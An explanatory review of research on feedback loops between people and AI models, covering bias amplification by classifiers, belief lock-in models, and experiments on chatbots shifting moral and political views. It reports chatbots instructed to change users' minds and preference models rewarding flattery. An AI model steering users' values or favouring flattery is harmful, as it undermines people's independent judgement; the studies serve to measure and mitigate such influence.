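Fifty people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The researchers had blended sad and happy expressions in known proportions, so every group had a right answer, and half of the groups were more sad than happy. People answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. More than half of this bias came from the first 25 of their 100 trials, in which they answered "more sad" 56.7% of the time, compared with 51.9% in the remaining 75.

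The researchers then trained a classifier, a neural network that sorts images into categories, on all 5,000 answers. They tested it on 300 new groups, and it labelled 65.3% of them "more sad", although only half were. When they trained the same network on the correct answers instead, it was right 96% of the time and showed almost no bias, so the bias came from the people's answers.

Finally, 50 new people judged faces alone for 150 trials and then with the classifier for 300. In each trial with the classifier, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer in 33% of the trials in which the classifier disagreed. Their first answers, given before they saw the classifier's, are a better measure of what they had learned. These were "more sad" 49.9% of the time when people worked alone, 50.7% in the first 50 trials with the classifier and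 61.4% in the last 50. By then, people had moved about three quarters of the way from the rate at which they answered "more sad" alone to the classifier's rate.

The new participants also started with a slight bias towards sadness, but it disappeared before they encountered the classifier. They then learned from the classifier a larger version of an error that people doing this task mostly outgrow with practice.

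### How a classifier exaggerates a slight tendency

The classifier behaved much like a maximising learner. Suppose that 35 out of 100 groups look clearly sad, 35 look clearly happy and 30 are hard to judge. People answer "more sad" for 75% of the clearly sad groups, 25% of the clearly happy ones and 60% of the unclear ones. Overall, that makes 26.25 + 8.75 + 18 = 53%. A classifier that learned these rates and always gave the likelier answer would label all the clearly sad groups and all the unclear ones "more sad", which makes 65%. A classifier that sampled its answers would reproduce the 53%. (These rates are invented to match the experiment's totals.)

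If this explanation is right, the same slight bias should grow more when the labels are noisier. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the network on four sets of labels. The table gives each bias as the percentage points by which "more sad" exceeded 50%.

| Training labels | Correct labels | Bias in the labels | Bias in the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 |
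| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers, 53% of them "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

When the labels are random, the faces give no clue to them, so "more sad" is always the slightly better guess, and the classifier made that guess every time. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) had already described this effect, in which a model predicts the most common category because the categories' frequencies are more informative than the features of each case. It also found that some classifiers trained on too little data give weak clues too much weight, which can create a bias even when the categories are equally common.

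Minorities can lose out for a related reason. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) analysed training on data from a larger and a smaller group. They showed that a model can come close to its final solution by learning little more than the majority's traits, and they calculated a minimum amount of extra training it needs to get closer.

Unlike the maximising learners in Griffiths and Kalish's chains, which exaggerated their own prior, this classifier had almost no bias of its own and exaggerated the bias of the people it was trained on. A loop between people and models could therefore move people away from their original views even if the model started with no bias.

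People can give different answers to a question about values without either side being wrong. If 55% of people would keep the promise to the uncle and 45% would take the $300, a model that always gives the more common answer will turn that narrow majority into unanimous advice to keep the promise.

### Human answers and the AI label

For comparison, Glickman and Sharot replaced the classifier with 50 people. Each studied 100 groups of faces labeled with the first participants' answers, then judged ten new groups. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not detectably different from the first participants' 53.1%. New participants who then saw these people's answers showed no detectable change in their own.

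The classifier could have had more influence because its answers were more biased or because people trusted an AI more. To separate these explanations, the researchers ran two more versions in which they misled participants about where the answers came from.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched after a disagreement | Average rise in "more sad" first answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
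| Classifier | AI | 33% | 6.4 |
| Classifier | A person | 17% | 3.9 |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 |
| People | A person | 11% | 0.9 |

Both explanations hold. The AI label strongly affected whether people switched answers, and its effect on their first answers grew over time. By the end, people who believed that human answers came from an AI answered "more sad" 54.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as the people they had learned from.

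The label may work differently for moral judgements. In *A moral Turing test*, 153 people read verdicts on dilemmas, each with a justification written by a person or an early GPT model. They guessed which had written each justification, and agreed more with those they believed were human. This could mean that people trust humans more on moral questions, or that they assume a human wrote whatever they find convincing. Landes and colleagues, who assigned the labels themselves, detected no difference. The extra trust that sped up learning about faces may be missing for moral questions, such as what the seller owes the uncle.

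### Moving dots and financial managers

Glickman and Sharot tested how an accurate AI would affect people by asking 120 participants to estimate what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. The participants worked with three simple algorithms for 30 trials each. One was always correct, one overestimated by 25 percentage points on average, and one made errors of about the same size in both directions.

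With the biased algorithm, people's average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Both effects were larger in follow-up experiments in which people worked for longer with only one algorithm. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured effects were about the same size. People may be poor judges of how much a model has influenced them, even on tasks with a correct answer.

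In another experiment, researchers asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. Fifty participants repeatedly chose which of six people, who differed in race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%.

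Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring a social attitude, but participants were judging who probably holds the job, not who ought to, and may have treated the pictures as evidence. Stable Diffusion had not learned from these participants, and the researchers wrote the dot algorithms by hand. Only the experiment with faces includes both directions of the loop.

### After the first turn

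In the experiment with faces, the classifier learned from people and then influenced people, but nobody retrained it on the people it had influenced. Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", but a single cycle cannot show whether the bias would keep growing.

In the example with 100 groups, suppose that people who have worked with the classifier answer "more sad" for 80% of the clearly sad groups, 70% of the unclear ones and 35% of the clearly happy ones. The overall figure is then 61%, as in the last trials of the experiment. A second classifier trained on their answers would still label 65% of the groups "more sad", because most answers for the happy groups are still "happy". But suppose instead that ten of the 35 happy groups are only slightly happy, and that people answer "more sad" for 52% of those ten and 28% of the other 25. The overall figure is still 61%, but the second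 classifier would also label those ten groups "more sad", bringing its total to 75%. Whether the bias grows through the loop therefore depends on how many close judgements pass 50%, which can't be worked out from the average.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) studies what happens over many rounds when some of a model's output returns as training data. In a hypothetical example, photographs of female health workers give no clue to whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse, and two thirds of the existing labels are "nurse". A model that always picks the most likely label will label every new photograph "nurse", so once its labels make up half of the data, the share of "nurse" labels is 83%. A model that samples labels according to their probabilities keeps the share at 67%.

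They also proved a limit on how far such a loop can drift. Suppose that one round of training changes the bias by at most δ, and that each round adds *m* new examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the model. Then the model's bias never differs from the original human bias by more than

δ(m + k) / m.

If δ is 2 percentage points and the model labels three examples for every one a person labels, the limit is 8 points, however many rounds there are. In the experiments, gender bias grew quickly in a model that labelled people's roles in photographs. Toxicity and repetition also grew in a language model, but much less when it sampled its text than when it searched for the most likely wording.

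The proof assumes that the model does not affect the people who label new examples. In the experiment with faces, people's own answers shifted by more than ten points, so their labels would not have kept the loop stable as the formula requires.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), an opinion paper, argues that biases compound, making each new model more biased than the last. It cites hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly. These experiments show how strongly a model can influence people, but compounding also requires the next model to exaggerate the biases in the answers of people the previous model has already influenced.

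### Moral and political judgements

No published study appears to have repeated the whole loop with moral or political judgements, but several have tested one direction at a time.

Studies using other tasks have also found that biased models influence people. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, had people classify images of fictional tissue samples with a simulated AI that consistently made one kind of error. The task was easy enough for people to do well alone, yet they picked up the AI's bias. Telling them that the AI was wrong 20% of the time reduced this effect more than telling them that it was right 80% of the time. In the last of three experiments, a warning gave some protection, but people who had the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without it.

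People may learn a bias more readily if they already lean that way. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, asked 782 people to choose character traits for strangers in photographs, with recommendations on screen. Recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped than before. Recommendations that went against the stereotypes reversed people's bias, but had less influence. Because people could see the recommendations as they chose, they may have been following advice rather than learning from it.

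Models can also shift moral and political judgements. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked with a model that followed either deontological principles, based on duties and rules, or utilitarian ones, based on overall consequences. People's moral inclinations moved towards the model's principles, and their views on public policy also changed. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes a similar experiment on political opinions, with 299 participants.

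Glickman and Sharot left open whether a learned bias lasts. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that shifts in 53 people's moral judgements were larger two weeks after the conversations than immediately after them. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to change people's minds, whereas Glickman and Sharot's classifier was not designed to persuade. In all these studies, the researchers chose the model's bias, so none shows people learning an exaggerated version of their own values.

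Influence in the other direction, from people to models, is better supported for opinions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, most often gave opposing answers. They trained three language models on mixtures of the two groups' answers and tested them on reworded versions of the questions. On average, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the mixture by 5 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model and the pair of groups. For example, if 70% of the training answers came from Democrats, a model that exaggerated by 12 points would side with Democrats 82% of the time.

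The exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues used the models' full probabilities instead of their most likely answers, so sampling the answers would not remove it entirely. Having the models reason before answering reduced it. On questions not covered in training, the models still leaned towards the larger group, but generally by less than the mixture did. The experiment also simplified opinion before training began by using each group's most common answer to represent the whole group, even when its members were closely divided.

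Not every bias in a model is an enlarged version of a common human one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined preference models, which developers train on human ratings and then use in place of human raters. Features such as flattery and padding correlated on average at 0.36 with these models' preferences but at −0.12 with people's. The models had picked up slight patterns in their training data and favoured features that people, if anything, disliked. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* compared models with 285 Americans and found that the models favoured inaction more strongly, probably because of the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

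Retraining can undo a model's learned leaning, depending on the method. Liu and colleagues gave a version of Llama leanings of different strengths towards one party, then retrained it on an even mixture of answers from both parties. Retraining it to reproduce example answers brought it close to neutral from every starting point. It stayed close to its earlier leaning when they used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Neutralising an extreme leaning with this second method took a clear majority of answers from the opposing party. If people's values shifted back after a period of model influence, a model retrained this way could be slow to follow.

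## A population that trusts a model which learns from it

In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, a bias passed from people to a model and back only once. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worked out what could happen if such an exchange never stopped. Lock-in is a state in which a belief or value dominates and contrary evidence no longer shifts it. In their mathematical model, a population can lock in a wrong belief even though nobody starts with a bias and everyone keeps collecting sound evidence.

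### How an opinion returns as evidence

The model contains N − 1 people and one AI, all trying to estimate the same number, such as how much relatives mind a broken promise on a scale from 0 to 100. In every round, each person makes a new measurement, perhaps by watching how one relative reacts. The measurements are right on average, but each has some random error.

We count the confidence in each estimate as a number of measurements. A person first multiplies the AI's confidence by λ₂, their trust in the AI. They then average their own measurements with the AI's latest estimate, weighting each by its confidence, and add the two confidences. The AI combines the people's estimates in the same way, multiplying each person's confidence by λ₁. People do not talk to each other. A trust of 1 leaves the other side's confidence unchanged, and a trust of 0 gives their estimate no weight.

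Suppose there are 100 people, both kinds of trust are 0.11, and only the people make measurements. After the first round, each person has a confidence of 1. In round 2, the AI multiplies each person's confidence by 0.11 and adds the results, which gives it a confidence of 11. By round 3, each person has made three measurements, and the AI's report adds 0.11 × 11 = 1.21, so each person's confidence is 4.21.

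The error starts in round 4, when the AI collects the people's new estimates and treats them as if they came only from the people's experience, although they already include the AI's own report. In round 5, everyone therefore receives the first round's measurements a second time, as part of what looks like new evidence. People make a similar mistake when they treat the AI as an independent observer, since part of its estimate came from them. Navarro and colleagues' jurors also counted a trial twice, but their votes were passed in only one direction along a chain, whereas here the same evidence can keep passing back and forth between the people and the AI.

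Qiu and colleagues think both mistakes are common. Developers train models on people's preferences as though earlier models had not influenced those preferences, and users tend to see a chatbot as a neutral third party.

### The threshold

Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the repeated evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, each repetition counts for less than the one before, and new measurements eventually outweigh them all. If it is above 1, the repeated evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a constant rate, so they soon have almost no effect.

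Qiu and colleagues proved that the population's estimates reach the true value if the product is 1 or less, and have no chance of reaching it if the product is greater. (The printed theorem refers to each person's private average, which always approaches the truth, but the proof is about the combined estimates.) They also ran 15 simulations at each of three values of the product. At 0.9, the estimates approached the truth. At 1, they still did, but the population became overconfident. At 1.1, every run settled on a wrong value.

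When N is 101, the product is 100λ₁λ₂, so lock-in requires a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction. Each side could discount the other's confidence by almost 90% and still help to lock in an error. The table, calculated from the equations, shows how sharply the outcome changes around that threshold.

| Trust in each direction | One person's confidence at round 50 | One person's confidence at round 100 |
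|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 220 | 480 |
| 0.10 | 650 | 2,550 |
| 0.11 | 6,100 | 760,000 |
| *Measurements actually made by all 100 people* | *5,000* | *10,000* |

The theorem does not specify the size of the final estimate's error. With a trust of 0.11, the final estimate is about as accurate as the average of everyone's measurements from 21 rounds. If a single measurement is typically off by 20 points, the final estimate will typically be off by less than half a point. Someone working alone would need about 2,100 rounds to do as well. A locked-in population can therefore be better informed than isolated individuals for a long time, although it is far too certain and has stopped learning.

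Errors that everyone shares do more damage. Suppose news of a family feud raises all measurements by 10 points during the first five rounds. With a trust of 0.11, the final estimate is still nearly 4 points too high. With a trust of 0.09, the error falls to about half a point by round 100 and keeps shrinking.

If trust stayed the same as the population grew, lock-in would be almost certain for an AI with millions of users. Qiu and colleagues caution that trust may fall as groups grow, since a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private discussion with five friends. For example, if the AI averages its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ₂ regardless of population size. Lock-in would then require people to give the AI's estimate more weight than its stated confidence warrants.

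People also differ in how much they trust an AI, so the quantity to compare with 1 is the sum, over all people, of each person's trust in the AI multiplied by the AI's trust in that person. If ten users each had a trust of 1 in the AI and it had a trust of 0.11 in each of them, the sum would be 1.1, even if everyone else ignored the AI.

A related model, from *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), has no runaway confidence. Each person receives one piece of information, only at the start, and then repeatedly averages other people's beliefs with the output of an AI trained on everyone's beliefs. The population always reaches a consensus, which is a weighted average of what people knew at the start. The AI can still do harm by changing whose information counts most. If it retrains slowly, some choices of training weights bring the consensus closer to a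 plain average of everyone's information across a wide range of social networks, but no choice does this reliably if it retrains too quickly, because it keeps learning from beliefs it has just shaped. Separate AIs for particular communities or topics did better than one AI for everyone.

### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played people with opinions on four claims from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The claims were that public discourse had become stupider since Donald Trump's first election, that population decline would be good for future generations, that the *Citizens United* ruling was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and that Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not leaving the Supreme Court after her second cancer diagnosis.

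The same model also played an authority that read the group's opinions and stated its own. The simulated people had instructions to treat the authority as an expert and update their opinions after consulting it. A larger model, GPT-4.1, placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions. On every topic, opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, the group began in two camps with an average near the middle, and after 200 rounds almost everyone was close to 0.9.

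The prompts may have produced some of this. They included instructions to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex, which discourages moderate answers. The simulated people also received no new evidence during the simulation, so it could not show whether contrary evidence would still change their views.

GPT-4.1 Nano played every part, so the groups may also have moved towards its own opinions, as a chain of identical learners would. Qiu and colleagues found that groups reached an extreme from several different starting distributions. If groups that began on opposite sides of a topic reached the same extreme, that would suggest the model's prior caused the shift, rather than lock-in.

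They had abandoned an earlier simulation in which 100 simulated users consulted a tutor and then edited a shared list of factual and moral statements. After each round of additions, a program cut the list back to 100 items. In one run, statements about research integrity eventually filled the whole list. In another, the dominant topic was the thalamus, a part of the brain, and in a third no topic took over. The runs ended differently, as we would expect if early accidents mattered. But the effect disappeared when the researchers stopped cutting the list, so they concluded that the lack of space had probably caused it. Chance had a similar effect in Cui and Yu's coin-flip chains.

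### Diversity in ChatGPT conversations

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They analysed 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. According to the paper, the users had agreed to share their conversations through the website Hugging Face between April 2023 and May 2024.

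The transcripts contain no direct measure of belief, so the researchers used the diversity of concepts in users' messages to look for early signs of lock-in. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Diversity is low if two concepts picked at random usually share a small branch. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

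Qiu and colleagues expected diversity to fall over time. Among these value-related concepts, it fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. They also expected the trend to turn downwards whenever the site switched to a newer version of a model, because the newer version would have learned from more recent human data. It did at all three switches they could test, but with another measure of diversity, it turned slightly upwards at one of them.

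They then followed the most active 1% of users, which helps rule out that a switch simply attracted different people. The estimated effect of a new version was negative in all six variants of this analysis, but statistically significant in only two, neither of which was the main variant. Among less active users, diversity tended to rise with use. The researchers suggest this is because people discover new uses for a chatbot over time, or because those who get less varied and less helpful answers stop using it.

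The overall trends may reflect changes in who was using the site. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months and found that individual habits barely changed. Changes across the population were about three times as large, because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. They also found that users in a larger release of WildChat resembled Copilot's most active users more than its typical ones. WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, which several people may share, so following one person over time is unreliable.

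Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that opened with the same 75 characters as many others, because most of these probably came from software using the site as a free service. When they put these conversations back, the evidence for both predictions became stronger. Automated traffic can therefore produce the pattern they predicted, and some of it may remain in the filtered data.

Even if new versions do narrow what people write about, that would not establish a loop, because a version could have this effect without having learned from those people. A narrower range of subjects also does not imply a narrower range of opinions, since a thousand people could all ask about abortion and disagree about it. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and say they do not know why diversity dropped.

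### Forgetting the start or freezing it

A chain of Griffiths and Kalish's learners converges to their prior wherever it starts, whereas in the lock-in model, chance events early on can permanently shift the population's estimates. The results differ because people in the lock-in model have no prior to return to, and because they pass on their confidence along with their estimates.

In the slider example, the expected average fell from 80 towards the prior's 50 because each learner gave the message it received the same weight as its prior, ten observations, however certain the sender was. Now suppose that each sender also passes on its confidence, so that the messages count as 10 observations, then 20, then 40, doubling each time. The averages become 65, 60, 58 and 57, and level off at about 56.3. The prior still moves the average towards 50 at every step, but its effect shrinks so quickly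 that about a fifth of the original 30-point gap remains.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) analyses a shared model that developers retrain on its users' writing. Retraining does not by itself make everyone write alike if writers' fixed preferences continue to influence how they write. If writers also conform to the current model, they and the model settle at an equilibrium, and retraining changes where it lies.

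An AI can also hold people to their past values without false confidence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap", in which an assistant closely matches a user's values and so earns trust and frequent use. Its influence then ties the user to the preferences it originally learned. If the laptop seller's assistant learned years ago that the seller put money first, it might keep advising on that basis after the seller had begun to see family differently.

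Cui and Yu's test, which compares chains with different starting points, could also distinguish a frozen belief from a prior. If groups freeze, their final beliefs will depend on where they began. Repeating the same start would also help, if the researchers keep watching after each group seems to have settled. Runs will differ from one another in both cases, but frozen groups will stay at the values they reach, while groups of sampling learners will keep changing.

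The timing of new evidence can also help distinguish a chain of identical learners from a locked-in population. Suppose one group receives contrary evidence near the beginning and another receives the same amount much later. In a chain of identical learners, the later evidence will have more effect on the final reading because the effect of the earlier evidence will have faded, whereas in a locked-in population only the early evidence will affect the final reading.

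Researchers have already run the first of these tests on groups made up only of language models. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss subjects such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The copies usually came to agree, but their initial opinions were a poor guide to what they would agree on. A forecast based on those opinions put the final ones in the right category (for, neutral or against) 32% of the time, about as often as guessing. Groups that began mostly against bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that began mostly in favour could turn against it. The model was biased in favour of veganism.

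Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, found more variety among eight smaller models. He measured how each model changed its belief in a claim after hearing another opinion, and used the results to simulate populations of 10,000 for 30 rounds. For three models, the starting belief had almost no effect on the final one. For four others, a starting difference of 40 percentage points shrank to roughly 7 to 20 points by the end. The last model's populations still followed their starting beliefs, which Dhayalkar attributes to a bias too weak to override them within 30 rounds. Distinguishing such slow drift from a belief that doesn't change would require a longer run.

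Populations of four of the models came to believe claims known to be false. This happened because small upward shifts in belief accumulated over many exchanges, not because of an early accident, so confident agreement on a falsehood is not enough to diagnose lock-in. Agreement can also be temporary. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026), all 72 populations of one model, Qwen2.5-14B, reached a consensus and later left it, and only 31 were in consensus at the end.

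These results suggest that, at least in groups of models, the outcome depends more on the models' own biases than on the group's starting point becoming fixed. The groups included no people, and no model was retrained on what people had come to believe, so the results do not test the loop that Qiu and colleagues describe.

### Tracking where a belief came from

The loop in the lock-in model depends on both sides failing to recognise evidence they have already counted, so the AI could break it alone. If the AI added up only the people's own measurements and left out what they had learned from it, its confidence would grow in step with the evidence, however much the two sides trusted each other. People would still count their own measurements again when the AI reported them back, but the AI would not add that repetition to its own count.

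In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to distinguish repeated evidence from new evidence. A typical question asks whether a valve is open and gives a prior probability of 65%. Ava, who was right in eight of ten earlier measurements, checks the valve and reports that it is open. Cleo reads Ava's report and repeats it without checking. Under the assumptions of the test, the correct probability is about 85%. Mistaking Cleo's report for a second, equally reliable measurement would raise it to about 94%.

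For comparison, the researchers trained versions of both models only to give the right probability for individual sets of reports. The new method also required a model to keep its answer the same after a repetition and to change it by the right amount after a new measurement, however many repetitions came before.

After eight repetitions of the same evidence, the ordinarily trained Qwen model's answers had shifted by an average equivalent to moving from 50% to 73%. With the new method, the equivalent shift was from 50% to 52%. Results for Phi were similar. The new method also reduced errors in responding to new evidence by 41% in Qwen and 44% in Phi.

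A model could achieve this kind of stability by ignoring everything it reads. Huang and colleagues tested for this with pairs of reports that had the same author and the same finding, but one was a copy and the other a new measurement. Although the models could read which was which, the ordinarily trained ones' responses to the two reports differed by only 3% to 7% of the correct amount, compared with 77% to 78% under the new method.

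The researchers also simulated a feedback loop. In each of three rounds, the more confident a model was in its conclusion, the more simulated people repeated it back to the model. The new method reduced the resulting drift by about 71% in Qwen and 91% in Phi. No real people took part, and the prompts always correctly identified copied reports.

Ordinary conversations rarely come with such labels. Someone who tells a chatbot that a promise to an uncle matters more than a hundred dollars may be drawing on years of family life or repeating what a chatbot said last month, and may not know which. A developer could search that person's past conversations for similar advice, but would miss advice that came through a friend who had asked the same chatbot. Even a complete record would not settle whether a feeling such as guilt counts as new evidence about a value, in the way that Ava's check counts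 as new evidence about the valve.

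## How strongly people and models move each other's values

The earlier table for alternating chains used invented prior strengths. To replace them, we need to know how far apart people's and models' values are before either influences the other, how much weight people give to what a model writes (w_H), and how much weight a model gives to what people write (w_A).

### The distance between people's and models' values

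Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from six companies to judge how wrong the behavior was in 116 short descriptions. A nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated the same descriptions from 0 to 4. Most described a violation of care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty. The models ranked these kinds of violation roughly as Americans had, but on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly and those of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The gap was widest for loyalty. At most companies, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average.

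The result for loyalty may not extend to the case of the uncle and his laptop. In one loyalty case, for example, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly the company did last year. Kirgis also suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. The human ratings come from a 2015 study, so changes in American opinion since then could explain part of the gap.

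In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They queried each model 150,000 times and converted both sets of answers into scores on ten basic values, such as tradition and achievement. On their measure, the two least similar countries were 0.484 apart. Most models were further than that from even the country they most resembled. About 92% of the squared distance came from differences in the average answers rather than in how much the answers varied.

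This comparison may make the models seem stranger than they are. Averaging cancels out differences between individuals, so countries' average values are closer together than individual people's values are. A person with strong opinions could also be further from every country's average than any two countries' averages are from each other.

Models also agree with one another on many questions, so switching chatbots will often not change the advice. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* by Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 42 questions about human nature, society and the purpose of life. They agreed on about half of the 119 positions. For instance, all favoured cooperation and considered the social order unjust. They disagreed about whether morality has a transcendent source and whether tradition is a source of knowledge,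 and only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B endorsed collectivism.

All of these comparisons depend partly on wording. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up. Zhang and colleagues spread their queries over 625 scenarios, which should reduce the problem. The models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested gave similar answers each time they took the survey on beliefs about the world, but this does not show that they would answer a reworded survey the same way.

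The studies use different scales, and none gives a distance we could use in the formula for a case like the laptop sale. We can still estimate what share of the distance people would move, whatever its size.

### How far people move towards a model

Experiments that give two groups opposite messages provide a simple estimate of w_H. If the experimenters assign people at random, both groups start with the same average prior, which cancels out when we subtract one group's result from the other's:

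w_H = (difference between the groups' later views) / (difference between the messages they read).

In the experiment by Landes and colleagues with 189 people, the group given selfish advice and the group given altruistic advice ended up about 13 points apart on the 100-point slider. If the advice was at the two ends of the slider, w_H is 0.13. If it was at 20 and 80, w_H is 0.22.

Research on slanted writing assistants largely began with Jakesch and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, a third had an assistant that praised social media, and a third had one that criticised it. Other people labelled each sentence as arguing that social media is good (1), bad (−1), or both or neither (0). Each assistant moved the average by about 0.29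 in its own direction. In a later survey, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant thought social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

When the assistants suggested a full sentence, it supported the intended side 86% of the time and was balanced 8% of the time. If the remaining 6% supported the other side, the two assistants' average positions were 0.8 and −0.8, which are 1.6 apart. The posts were 0.58 apart, so w_H for the text is 0.36. The same scale gives about 0.21 for the survey answers. (This uses the reported effects of 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, and a standard deviation of 0.82 that we can work out from the answers of people who wrote alone.)

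The figure for text is higher partly because some of the text came from the assistant. Participants accepted 11.5% of their sentences whole from the assistant and wrote about another 25% jointly with it. Those who finished in under 160 seconds moved by 0.38, while those who took four to six minutes moved by 0.20, which would put w_H at about 0.48 and 0.25 respectively. People chose how long to spend, so the quick writers may have differed in other ways, such as caring less about the topic.

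The follow-up experiments with 2,582 people found a similar effect on attitudes. In *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Dolan (2026) reports that an assistant that favoured standardised testing moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. If people who wrote alone averaged 3 and the suggestions expressed a view at 5, w_H is just under 0.25. Opinions also shifted among the users who accepted none of the assistant's words, about 30% of the total. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. In the second experiment, the researchers measured each person's change directly, using opinions recorded weeks earlier. Warning people about the slant, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

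Conversation can also change moral ratings. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for a stricter rating if theirs was below 5 and a more lenient one if it was above 5. The average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 when the chatbot argued for strictness and fell from 7.48 to 6.98 when it argued for leniency. If the chatbot was in effect arguing for the most extreme rating in each direction, w_H is 0.22 for strictness and 0.08 for leniency.

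Those two figures may be too high, because people who give an unusually low or high rating tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, with or without a chatbot. The control condition alone does not rule this out, since its average combined low and high ratings. The researchers report that further checks ruled it out.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Estimated w_H |
|---|---|---|
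| Landes and colleagues | Verdicts on dilemmas after reading advice | 0.13 |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Opinion in a later survey | 0.21 |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Opinion in text written with the assistant | 0.36 |
| *Brief chatbot interactions*, stricter | Ratings straight after a conversation | 0.22 |
| *Brief chatbot interactions*, more lenient | Ratings straight after a conversation | 0.08 |

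Most of the estimates lie between 0.1 and 0.25, which is surprisingly close for experiments on such different questions. They all come from single sessions with a model that the researchers had told which side to take. An ordinary chatbot usually presents several sides, so its position would be closer to the reader's and the shift would be smaller, even with the same w_H.

### Whether the shift lasts

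A model may also shift people's values without taking a side. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 Americans write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay, and complete a questionnaire about their values after each one. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations.

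After the conversations, people gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones. On a questionnaire with a six-point scale, this shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points larger than in the group that only read. Most of it came from greater emphasis on achievement and power, and all three models produced it. By the end of the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a model, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared. We cannot convert the shift into a w_H because the models did not argue for a position we could measure distance from. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time spent on the dilemma may have contributed to the shift.

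Shifts from slanted conversations have lasted longer. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with either the duty-based or the consequence-based model. The researchers measured both moral leanings before the conversations, during that session and two weeks later. After two weeks, 57% of the difference between the two groups' shifts remained for duty-based leanings, and 83% remained for consequence-based leanings. In the experiment with the nine-point scale, the average ratings had moved slightly further in the chatbot's direction after two weeks, to 4.67 and 6.81.

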